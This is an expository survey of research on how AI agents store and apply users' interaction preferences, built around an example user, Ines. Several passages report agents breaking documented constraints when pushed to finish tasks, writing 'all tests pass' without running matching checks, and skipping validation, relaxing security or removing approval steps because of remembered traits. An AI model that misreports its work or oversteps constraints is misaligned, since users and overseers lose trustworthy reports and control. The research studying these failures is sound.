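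The comparison covered four memory systems. Simple RAG searches the raw messages. Mem0 and MemOS search memories that a language model has prepared from the conversations. All three use the user's latest message as the query and add the ten best matches to the agent's input, with a limit of 4,000 tokens in total. In the fourth system, a language model summarises older conversations in a file, and the agent reads the whole file. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the four models.

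| Memory | Correct setting | Correct at work and in private life | Correct before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Simple RAG | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| File | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Correct setting supplied | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Agents with the three search systems did no better than agents without memory and little better than random choice, which would get 45.2% of the settings right. The file added 9.6 points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6). It added about 20 points for one user and less than 5 for two others, so the average could be quite different with another four users.

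The second column covers the 18 preferences whose settings differ between work and private life, and the agent has to get both settings right. The file made this harder. In 26.9% of these pairs, the agent applied the setting from one context in the other. For example, one user asked the agent to handle one task at a time in a private session. The file recorded this as a general rule, and three of the four models then followed it at work, where the user wanted something else.

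The third column covers the 20 settings that changed. With the file, the agent got only about a quarter of these settings right both before and after the change, though this was more than double its score without the file.

To find out why search helped so little, the researchers had two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 read the agent's input from just before it made a choice. The input contained an applicable preference in 60 of 111 cases with the file, but in only 7 of 334 with the search systems. More than half of the inputs from each search system contained only past events, such as which tasks the agent had done and for whom.

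In one case, a user at work had objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent. All four stores contained the objection, but Simple RAG returned only the reminder, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other events. With all three, the agent chose frequent contact, the opposite of what the user wanted. With the file, it chose correctly. In a second case, about handling several topics at once, the search systems again stored the preference but didn't retrieve it. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they are consistent with the low number of preferences in the inputs.

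The same kinds of system do better with preferences about content. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences such as liking small gatherings more than large conferences, and found that advanced memory systems extracted them precisely. Li and colleagues point out that agents with Mem0 or MemOS answered most of *PERMA*'s questions correctly. This supports the idea that search works better for some kinds of preference than others, although the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks.

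MemPABench measured interaction preferences but didn't test urgency norms, quality bars or risk appetite. One result suggests that these would be at least as difficult. With every memory system, agents had more trouble with preferences about what they do, such as whether they ask before acting, than with preferences about how their replies read. Ines's standards for checking figures and testing releases are also about what the agent does.

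The results may also understate how well search can work, because the systems used the user's message as the query. An agent that searched for "what has Ines objected to in board papers?" might find her correction. In the bottom row of the table, agents almost always choose the right setting when it is in their input, although their behaviour doesn't always match the choice.

### Notes that the agent reads in full

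*MultiSessionCollab* also found that agents did better with notes they read in full than with Mem0, although Mem0 did help in this study. The benchmark has 100 simulated users with three interaction preferences each. Every user works through 20 problems from each of five sets, one problem per session. The sets cover subjects such as mathematics, logic and medicine. After each session, the agent revises its notes on how the user wants to be helped. It reads all the notes at the start of the next session, and before each reply a separate model call selects the relevant ones and adds them to the input again.

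| Memory (with Llama-3.3-70B) | Problems solved | Corrections per session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 2.98 |
| Mem0 | 43.3% | 2.19 |
| Notes read in full | 46.4% | 1.96 |

Mem0 probably helped because these users explicitly state a preference whenever a reply violates it, and refuse to continue until the agent complies. Their preferences also don't depend on context or change over time. Ines's "take it out" is more like the reactions in MemPABench.

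According to *MultiSessionCollab*, Mem0 tended to store facts from the agent's answers, while the notes described how the user wanted the agent to behave. In Ines's case, Mem0 might record that the lease paper included a forecast, while the notes might record that she wouldn't defend it.

How much notes help depends on the model that writes them. A much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, helped users solve 36.2% of problems without notes and 35.2% with them. Training it with a reward for notes that covered all of the user's complaints and invented nothing raised the figure with notes to 39.6%.

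Agents with notes did about as well as agents that had the user's actual list of preferences, and sometimes better. The researchers attribute this to details in the notes about when a preference applies and what satisfied the user. For example, the note "she accepted a price range from the signed quote" would probably help Ines's agent more than the note "she wants accuracy".

The study also had 19 people adopt preferences from the researchers' list and work with each agent for three sessions. By the third session on coding problems, the median conversation took 6 turns with notes and 10 without. Participants found the notes less useful when the sessions mixed coding, writing and mathematics. They also said a learned preference was less effective than one they restated in the session.

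### A summary of fixed length

A file that grows with every session will eventually take up too much of the model's input. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, trained a small model to keep what it knows about a user within 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The model reads the history in eight pieces of up to 5,000 tokens and rewrites its memory after each one:

new memory = f(next piece of history, old memory)

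Here f is the model itself. It then answers a question using only the final memory. In training, the model receives its reward for the answer, so it has to learn what to keep before it knows the question.

The histories came from simulated users who mostly revealed their preferences in passing, for example by mentioning a favourite food in an email they wanted help with. Each multiple-choice question had four reasonable answers, but only one suited the user.

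| Model | Input | Multiple choice | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained to keep a memory | 2,048-token memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |
| Same model, trained on full histories | Up to 32,000 tokens | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat, no special training | Up to 32,000 tokens | 45.6% | 46.2% |

The short memory lost no accuracy and used about a sixteenth of the tokens. The lead on free-form answers is less certain than it looks, because GPT-5-Chat graded them in both training and testing, and the small model may have learned to write answers that GPT-5-Chat scores highly. GPT-5-Chat is also more than a year old, so current models might do better without special training.

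It is unclear whether such a summary would keep Ines's correction. The training questions were about personal tastes and circumstances, and Jiang and colleagues' example mentions cooking, photography and a pollen allergy. A model trained this way might record that Ines likes hiking and leave out the lease forecast. A supplier could train it on questions about working standards instead, but would need histories that contain such standards.

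The untrained models also struggled to tell the user's preferences from other people's. They got 42.1% of questions right when the preference was the user's own, but only 17.5% when they had to make that distinction. Ines often passes on requests from board members, so her agent could easily record the chair's standards as hers.

The last design uses a reward model and keeps no text. A reward model scores possible outputs by how much people would like them, and a personal version would predict one user's scores. Jiang and colleagues cite one such approach, P-RLHF, which learns a compact representation of each person's preferences. Trained on enough of Ines's corrections, a personal reward model could give a pension paper a lower score for a shaky forecast. The agent could then write several drafts and keep the one with the highest score, without looking up stored requirements.

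It could also learn standards that neither she nor the agent had put into words. But like other memory in weights, it would be hard to inspect or edit, and it would probably need far more examples than she has given. The numbers that represent her would also mix her reasons together. If she objected to a forecast because it was wrong and to a paragraph because it was dull, both objections would lower the score, and the agent couldn't tell from the score which standard it had missed.

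### Deciding what to store

Another way to limit the size of a memory store is to leave things out from the start. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) tests whether an agent can do this by skipping whole sessions. Its 20 simulated users have an average of 54 sessions each over 17 months. Some sessions belong to long projects and others are one-off questions, and the same topic can be either, depending on the user. Travel planning, for example, might be a long honeymoon project for one user and an occasional question for another.

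The store holds at most 200 entries and tends to discard the oldest first. When the system had information about which sessions to skip, the store still contained the needed facts 61.8% of the time instead of 52.3% for Mem0, and 60.6% instead of 56.0% for another system, Memory-R1. The gain was larger when the store was smaller.

Most of the gain disappeared when a language model had to decide which sessions to skip. Judging each session alone, or with summaries of recent ones, worked worse than storing everything. The best method kept a running list of the user's projects, but it did only slightly better than storing everything. It also failed when a long project turned into occasional questions, because it kept treating them as part of the project.

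The approach has a further problem with standards. One-off sessions in the benchmark contain nothing that the agent needs later. The agent may never need the contents of Ines's one-off travel note again, but if she replies "typos are fine, just send it", it needs that reply for the next internal note. It would be better to decide separately whether to store a session's content and whether to store the user's reaction to the work.

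### What current products save

Besides the user's instruction files, Claude Code reads notes that it has written for itself. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, this "auto memory" is on by default, but Claude doesn't add to it in every session. It saves something, such as a debugging insight, a preferred code style or a working habit, if it decides that would be useful in a future conversation. Each project has its own notes, so a lesson from Ines's expenses software wouldn't automatically apply to other software.

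Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of auto memory. If each of Ines's 21 tasks produced two one-line notes, the agent would have 42 lines after six weeks and reach 200 after about seven months. Until then, it could read everything it had learned about her standards without searching. After that, it would have to merge notes, drop some or load only those that fit the task.

Claude Code already lets a user attach a rule to certain files, so that the rule loads only when Claude works with one of them. Ines could attach her rule about approving payment changes to the payments folder. She could do the same with a rule for board papers if she kept them all in one folder.

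More specific instructions are meant to take precedence when instructions conflict. Claude Code loads company policy first, then the user's general instructions, the project's instructions and the user's private notes on the project. But later instructions don't replace earlier ones, and Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two that contradict each other. If one of Ines's files rules out estimates in board papers and another requires a forecast in every lease paper, she can't be sure which instruction Claude will follow.

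According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT instead separates details the user explicitly asked it to remember from information it takes from past chats. It doesn't remember every detail of past chats, so OpenAI advises users to save anything it should always keep in mind. Ines could save her standard by writing "remember that I don't want estimates in board papers". If she only wrote "take it out", the instruction would remain part of a past chat that ChatGPT may or may not use.

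It's also harder for her to see everything that ChatGPT can draw on. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* lists a memory summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps. According to a reply in the forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, the FAQ explains that the summary may not include every memory.

ChatGPT appears to be better at remembering facts than at following preferences. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own score for factual recall in the 2026 version as 82.8%, compared with 71.3% for preferences. The scores come from different measures, so the gap is only suggestive.

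OpenAI's developer guide has the clearest rule for conflicts. The user's latest message overrides notes from the current session, which override the permanent notes. The guide's AI travel agent first saves a preference as a session note, with a date and a few keywords. After the session, a separate job moves lasting preferences into the permanent notes and removes duplicates and contradictions. OpenAI calls this the most error-prone stage, because it can lose useful details or make a passing remark permanent.

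A traveller who normally prefers aisle seats can therefore ask for a window seat on one flight without changing the stored preference. Similarly, Ines could ask for a forecast in the pension paper and still get later board papers without one. But the guide's agent takes notes only from explicit messages. If she had deleted the lease forecast without saying anything, the agent would not have saved a note.

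## Getting the agent to act on what it has learned

Suppose the agent did save the note "no figures she can't defend in board papers" and reads it when Ines asks for the pension paper. It may still deliver a paper with a forecast she can't defend. *TellOnce* calls this the access–compliance gap, because the agent has access to a preference but its finished work doesn't comply with it.

The researchers measured the gap with real corrections, which is rare in this field. They extracted 142 records from 32 long transcripts of one person's coding sessions, each pairing a correction with behaviour that violated it. They made 19 test tasks from these records, removed the preference from each request, and wrote 29 checks on the results, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files. They built the memory stores from the other 123 records. Six models did the tasks under five conditions.

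| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The request only | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with a scope and criteria, checked during the work | 70.1% |

Better retrieval alone couldn't have closed this gap, because agents with every rule in their input still failed 45% of the checks. Leaving out the irrelevant rules didn't help. Often the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan but didn't follow it. In other cases it treated the preference as less important than finishing the task. Checking during the work helped a good deal, though agents still failed three checks in ten. The percentages reflect one person's preferences, so they could be quite different for Ines.

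### Where the preference gets lost

An agent can fail to act on a preference for several reasons. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) separated these reasons by testing each preference twice. One test asked the agent directly, for example, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other gave it a task where the answer should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning allergies. They tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 invented people. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history in its input, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% with the whole history and 54.6% with Mem0.

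The researchers then took all 722 cases in which the agent with Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it. They added the original conversation to the agent's input. If the agent now acted on the preference, they counted the case as a retrieval failure. If not, they stated the preference in a sentence. If that worked, they counted the case as a comprehension failure, because the agent had the conversation but hadn't worked out the preference from it. They counted the rest as application failures.

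| How the user had expressed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Left for the agent to infer | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

Ines's agent could easily misunderstand her correction, "I can't defend this number, take it out." It would probably do better if it worked out the standard behind the correction when she made it and stored that standard as a sentence.

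Feng and colleagues' agents failed to apply about 117 of the roughly 1,800 preferences they could recall, while *TellOnce*'s agents failed 45% of the checks with the rules in their context. But Feng and colleagues' agents only had to write one reply that a language model judged to take more account of the preference than a reply written without memory, whereas *TellOnce*'s agents had to meet the preference in the finished work of a coding task.

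Some preferences were also harder to act on than to remember. The systems recalled preferences about therapy and emotions best, yet acted on them less often than on any other kind except health. Feng and colleagues suggest that it takes more reasoning to connect such preferences to a task. Applying Ines's note to the pension paper also takes more reasoning, because the agent has to work out which figures rest on assumptions she couldn't defend.

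### Why long tasks widen the gap

An agent can become less likely to follow even a trivial rule as it works. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, most of them with an instruction to begin every function with a fixed comment. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. If the odds fell steadily at that rate, an agent that complied 75% of the time at first would comply 63% of the time ten functions later.

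The actual decline was uneven. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no clear overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs replication. Varying the instruction file's length from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference, so Ines probably couldn't fix the problem by shortening hers.

An agent can also break a rule after many turns on other topics. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with rules such as "ask before deleting any email". The user stated the rule, talked about other things for 56 to 160 turns, and then resumed the original task. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs, compared with only 1.0% when the user repeated the rule or the conversation was short. The long conversations were only about 6,000 tokens,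 so the model could easily read the whole history.

Small risks of this kind add up. Shen and colleagues show that if an agent has a probability of at least ε of breaking a rule at each opportunity, its chance of breaking it at least once in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If Ines's agent had a 2% chance of forgetting her approval rule at each of 50 payment changes, it would have a 64% chance of forgetting it at least once.

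In longer tasks, the rule may disappear from the input because agents shorten their history when it grows too long. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, explains that a method designed to keep task-relevant information can drop a restriction that hasn't come up again. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which analysed more than 3,100 recorded runs, found that agents have more trouble retaining constraints as the context grows.

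Developers also make agents persistent so that they finish long tasks. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a documented constraint. Persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. Violations remained common when the user was silent, agreed or expressed trust. They fell to roughly the level without persistence only when the user questioned the basis of each action before allowing the next. If Ines did that for every task, she would lose most of the time the agent saves her.

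### From a correction to a check

*TellOnce*'s own system, which shares its name, does some of this questioning automatically. It works in six steps:

1. A language model reads each message from the user and decides whether it might contain a correction. If in doubt, it assumes that it does.
2. The model uses the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what she still accepts, and supports its interpretation with exact quotations from her message. It stores nothing if the requirement applies only to the current task, as in "for this refactor only, add no dependencies", or if it can't tell what she wants or where it applies.
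3. It records the behaviour she wants, with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and compares this with the existing rules. It can keep, revise or replace an old rule or add a new one, but it removes a requirement only if she explicitly withdraws it.
4. It chooses a way to check the rule. A program can check a word limit, for example, while a language model checks rules that need interpretation. If no check is reliable, the agent still sees the rule as guidance. If the rule itself is ambiguous, the agent doesn't see it.
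5. It tests the check on three to nine invented examples. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. The system uses the check only if those labels and the check's own results all match the expected answers.
6. In later tasks, it gives the agent the rules that apply. It can check an action before the agent takes it, a file after the agent writes it, and the reply before delivery. When a check fails, it can block the action or ask for a revision, up to three times per request in the main tests.

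The second step is cautious. In a test with 192 instructions, the system rejected all 48 meant for one task and postponed a decision on all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It stored 113 of the 120 meant to last. "I can't defend this number, take it out" mentions neither board papers nor later tasks, so the system might well store nothing. Ines would have more success with "in board papers, leave out numbers I can't defend". Like OpenAI's example travel agent, the system wouldn't learn from an edit made without comment.

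The main tests used three simulated users and two sets of tasks: ClawArena, in which agents answer questions and edit files in a changing workspace, and travel planning from MemoryArena. Agents learned from corrections on some tasks, then did new ones without corrections. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable preference. PGMem is a memory system that links a user's traits and memories in a graph.

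| Model and tasks | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
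| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

Even without checks, TellOnce's rules beat PGMem in every row, so much of the improvement came from turning corrections into clear rules. Checking and revision cut violations by a further 15 to 16 points on ClawArena but by less than 3 on travel planning. Showing the agent only the relevant rules instead of all of them helped by 1.0 to 4.8 points. The agents' task scores hardly changed.

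These results may overstate how well TellOnce works. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the simulated corrections, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the violations, so the scoring could miss the same violations as the checks. When tested against 790 moments from five real researchers' work, the simulation method was good at predicting when they would correct the agent, but its corrections matched the preference behind the real ones only 66.8% of the time. TellOnce also used extra computation that the methods it was compared with didn't get.

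Another test was closer to learning a quality standard, because the simulated user gave feedback on how well the agent had done its coding tasks. After learning from 60 tasks, TellOnce raised the average quality score of first deliveries on 49 new tasks from 36.4 to 38.2 with Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with Sol. These gains are much smaller than the drop in violations.

### Which standards can an agent check?

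Many standards leave no trace in the finished work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) extracted 14,902 instructions from files that developers had written for coding agents. At most 44.0% were explicit, called for a concrete action, and left evidence in the result. For example, an instruction to run a program that looks for coding errors is clear, but the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it.

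The researchers could check 2,053 of the instructions against real code changes made by agents. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. These figures are rough, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes and about three in ten of the checking programs were faulty. But the split between always and never persisted among instructions with at least five relevant changes. If Ines's agent ignores a rule a few times, she should probably reword it or add a check instead of waiting for the agent to improve.

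Her three standards differ in what an agent can check and when.

| Standard | What a program can check | What needs judgement | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency norm | Time used and time left | How long the remaining work will take | Before each long step |
| Quality bar | Whether figures match the accounts | Whether a paper is good enough for the board | Before delivery |
| Risk appetite | Whether tests ran; whether a release touches payments | How likely a failure is, and whether she would accept it | Before the action |

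If the agent checks the time only when it delivers a note, it can't prevent the note from being late. It needs to compare the time left with the work left while it can still cut some of that work.

A language model can judge some aspects of quality. *TellOnce*'s model-based checker was right about 45 of 48 pieces of work, but it was applying six specific rules. "Good enough for the board" gives a checker little to look for, so its verdict would mostly be the model's own opinion. The agent could check parts of the standard instead, such as whether every forecast has a source. In another of *TellOnce*'s tests, 19 of 31 rules were impossible to judge reliably from the available evidence, and the system correctly wrote no checks for any of those 19.

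Risk checks have to come before the action, because TellOnce can comment on a completed operation but can't undo it. Shen and colleagues built a system that puts an earlier rule back into the agent's input when a related task comes up, then audits each action before the agent takes it. With GPT-5.5, violations in the long conversations fell from 12.4% to zero, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. With a much smaller model, violations fell from 31.1% to 4.3% with the rule restored, to 2.1% with auditing alone, and only to 28.0% with a prompt reminder.

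The audit should use records of what happened, not the agent's account of it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study in which some agents wrote "all tests pass" without a matching check. It also reports that *ContextCov* (2026), which turns instruction files into checks outside the model, achieved 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

However, a check that blocks the agent turns a soft requirement into a hard one. Three rounds of revision could make an internal note more polished than Ines wants and an hour late. A failed quality check on a note should therefore produce a warning that the agent can weigh against the time left. Blocking is better for payment changes, which she wants to approve first.

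### Current instructions come first

A current instruction should override a learned requirement when they conflict, as with OpenAI's travel agent. TellOnce includes a reminder of this whenever it gives the agent learned rules. It changes a stored rule only when the user signals a lasting change, for example with "from now on".

The checks have to follow the same order. If Ines asks for a forecast in the pension paper, the agent must also suspend any check that would make it remove the forecast. TellOnce takes her latest instruction into account when selecting rules, which should prevent such conflicts if it interprets the instruction correctly.

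An instruction overrides only the standards it contradicts. If Ines writes "I need the lease paper today", she has changed her usual deadline but hasn't said that the figures can be wrong. The agent should drop optional material before it skips any checking, and tell her if it can't both finish and check the paper today. "Ship it now" is harder to interpret when a release touches payments, because she may be approving that or may not know about it. Shen and colleagues treat a safety rule as valid until the user explicitly changes or withdraws it. By that standard, the agent should tell her that the release touches payments and ask for her approval before shipping.

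## Applying one case's lesson too widely

Suppose Ines returns the lease paper with the comment "check these figures against the accounts", and the agent stores "Ines wants figures checked against the accounts". A week later, the agent spends forty minutes confirming the mileage rate in a travel note she wanted within the hour. Her comment was about a board paper, but the agent recorded it as a rule for all figures.

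Now suppose the agent stores the right rule, "in board papers, check figures against the accounts". It may still delay the travel note if it follows the rule without considering whether the rule applies there. Ines gets a late note either way, but an agent that records her rules too broadly needs better evidence about where they apply, while one that misapplies correct rules needs to judge each new task better. Researchers use "over-personalization" for any case where a stored preference affects a task it shouldn't, so their results sometimes mix the two errors.

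### From one correction to a scope

Suppose board papers make up 30% of the work Ines assigns, and the agent is considering two explanations for her comment. The wide rule is that her standards are higher than the agent assumed for all work, and the narrow rule is that they are higher only for board papers. The agent initially gives the wide rule a probability of 0.7 and the narrow rule 0.3.

If the wide rule is true and her corrections fall on tasks at random, each correction has a 30% chance of falling on a board paper. If the narrow rule is true, every correction falls on one. After one correction on a board paper, Bayes' rule therefore gives

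P(wide) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.41

The first column of probabilities in the table continues this calculation. The other two change one assumption each.

| Corrections so far, all on board papers | P(wide) if corrections fall at random | P(wide) if the agent has written only board papers | P(wide) if Ines reads board papers more closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
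| 1 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

If the agent has only written board papers, every correction will be to a board paper, whichever rule is true. Even a hundred corrections would leave the probability at 0.7. The agent would learn a lot about Ines's standard for board papers without learning anything about whether it also applies to her notes.

The last column is probably more realistic. Ines reads board papers line by line and skims notes, so most of her corrections would fall on board papers even if she had a higher bar for everything. The table assumes that 80% would. Three corrections then lower the probability of the wide rule only to 0.54, and an agent that ignored her reading habits would be far too sure of the narrow rule.

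A correction on an internal note would be much more informative, because she wouldn't make one if the narrow rule were correct. The agent could then be almost certain that the narrow rule is wrong, unless she might have corrected the note for another reason.

The agent can also choose only from scopes it has considered. Her comment on the lease paper could apply to "board papers", "papers about property" or "anything the auditors might read". Partial pooling avoids the choice by moving each estimate part of the way toward the overall average, which works for a number such as a quality bar but not for a rule that either applies or doesn't. Most language-model agents neither compare scopes nor pool estimates. They write one sentence in the memory store, and its wording determines the scope.

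### Feedback that spreads

In the early study *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far feedback spreads beyond its scope. They collected 100 pieces of feedback that should apply only in some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". They wrote half themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest. They gave each one to a small model, Mistral-7B, and compared its new answers with its original ones.

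On requests where the feedback applied, the score measured how well the answers followed it, on a scale from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). On other requests, the score measured how much the answers had changed in the direction of the feedback or away from it, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Method | Following the feedback where it applies | Change where it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
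| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training only on requests where it applies | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt in the first row included an instruction to use the feedback only where it applied, but the feedback still changed many other answers. An agent that reads its notes at the start of a session works in much the same way.

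C3PO, the researchers' own method, trains the model on examples of where the feedback should stop. For each piece of feedback, GPT-4 invents requests where it applies and others that only resemble these. If the user wants code without explanations for Python questions, a request to write a queue in Python is in scope. "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" also mentions Python but needs a normal answer. A third set of requests, such as a question about the Haitian revolution, comes from an existing collection and has nothing to do with the feedback. Training then minimises the sum

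loss = L_change(in scope) + λ₁ × L_keep(unrelated) + λ₂ × L_keep(similar but out of scope)

L_change is small when the model prefers answers that follow the feedback over its original answers. L_keep is small when the model still gives its original answers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Without the last two terms, the method is the same as the one in the third row of the table, which did worse on both measures.

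The model is several generations old, so the exact scores matter less than the comparison between methods. The test was also easier than Ines's case in one respect, because feedback like the emoji example is explicit about which requests it covers. Given "I can't defend this number, take it out", GPT-4 would have to guess, and training would then build that guess into the weights.

An agent with a memory store can still test a lesson against similar requests that may be out of scope. Before saving Ines's comment as a rule, it could list a few related tasks, such as an email to the landlord, an agenda for the board and an internal note about the new warehouse, and decide whether the rule applies to each. It could ask her about any it can't decide. The system in *TellOnce* does something similar when it tries out its checks on invented examples.

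### Personal traits that change tool settings

Applying a preference too widely can do more harm when the agent uses a tool than when it writes, because the person who assigned the task rarely sees the settings the agent chose. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts about someone's private life change the settings an agent chooses for work tasks.

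In one of the paper's 105 scenarios, the user manages the product catalogue of a home-goods retailer. The agent's memory includes the facts that he takes three-minute showers, skims novels and never backs up his phone. He asks the agent to merge a large supplier file into the live catalogue a few days before a sale. In the paper's worked example, the agent chose "comprehensive" validation and a "deep" search for duplicates without these memories, but "quick" validation and a "fuzzy" search with them.

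The researchers tested five traits in seven professional fields. For each scenario, they wrote five or six memories that expressed the trait and a matching set of neutral ones. They then measured the percentage of important settings that were worse than in a run without memories. The table gives this percentage for two of the eight models, first with neutral memories and then with memories that expressed the trait.

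| Trait in memory | Typical change for the worse | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haste | Skips validation, shortens time limits | 8% → 48% | 5% → 88% |
| Frugality | Picks cheaper service levels, retries less | 7% → 53% | 6% → 86% |
| Minimalism | Reduces logging, turns off metadata | 5% → 48% | 1% → 83% |
| Tolerance of risk | Relaxes security, skips the means to undo a change | 6% → 49% | 6% → 81% |
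| Self-reliance | Removes approval steps | 9% → 52% | 9% → 61% |

Across all eight models, results got worse in 38% to 83% of the settings with the traits in memory, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

Two of the five traits, haste and risk tolerance, are close to Ines's standards for urgency and risk. Thoroughness was not among the traits, so the study didn't test whether a memory of a careful person makes an agent check too much. It measured quality only in cases where haste led the agent to check too little.

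These percentages come from worst cases. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each scenario and revised it over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible, and the memories often contained the same words as the tool settings, such as "quick". Dabas and colleagues also ran each scenario with memories from a different scenario that expressed the same trait but shared no words with the task. With these memories, the increase over neutral memories was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4. Shared wording therefore explains only part of the effect. Dabas and colleagues did not estimate how often this happens to ordinary users.

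In these tests the model read each memory in full, including the shower or the novel, so it had enough information to tell that the memory was irrelevant. In another test, a simulated user mentioned the habit in a short chat, and one of three memory systems (Mem0, MemPalace or SimpleMem) selected what to store. The systems often dropped the situation and stored the preference as a general instruction. An agent that later read "prefers quick checks" could not tell that the user had been talking about his meals.

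It isn't clear that losing the context made the results worse. With the memory systems, 35% to 41% of GPT-5.4's settings deteriorated, compared with 50% when it read the full memories. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 71% to 73%, compared with 80%. The rates may have been lower because the systems failed to retrieve some memories. The simulated user also encouraged a general reading, because the researchers had scripted it to turn the habit into an outlook on life. In one conversation reproduced in the paper, the user explains why he eats so fast and adds, "I tend to approach most things this way", so a system that recorded this as a general preference was not entirely wrong.

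In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, memories of a user's trait shifted the internal activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way. When the researchers shifted the activations back, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. The model apparently treated a description of the user as an instruction. Telling GPT-5.4 to sort its memories by relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones reduced the share of worsened settings only from 50% to 33%.

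Ines's agent could make this mistake without knowing anything about her private life. If she replies "typos are fine, just send it" to a travel note, the agent may save "prefers speed to polish" to memory and skip the long test before the next release. A note and a release are much more alike than a shower and a product catalogue, so the agent has less reason to notice that the preference is out of place. The benchmark deliberately leaves out such in-between cases because nobody could score them objectively.

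### Preferences that models fail to ignore

An agent can retrieve even a correctly scoped preference for the wrong task, since retrieval often selects notes by their resemblance to the request. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help him sleep. The request and the preference are both about sound, so the agent retrieves the preference and recommends fast tracks.

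The RPEval benchmark pairs everyday requests with stored preferences. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it or play no part. The models were told to judge actively whether each preference applied. When a preference should have played no part, people recognised this 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%.

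The task was much harder when it involved several preferences at once. People classified every preference for a request correctly 73% of the time, while the models did so 2% to 6% of the time. In their written answers, the models rarely overlooked a preference that mattered. They mostly limited their suggestions to the user's usual tastes or added personal suggestions that the request didn't call for.

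Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the pattern is weak. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the least capable of the four models tested did worst on single preferences. All four models are also more than a year old.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, considers how the user would have phrased the request if he had wanted the preference to apply:

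P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

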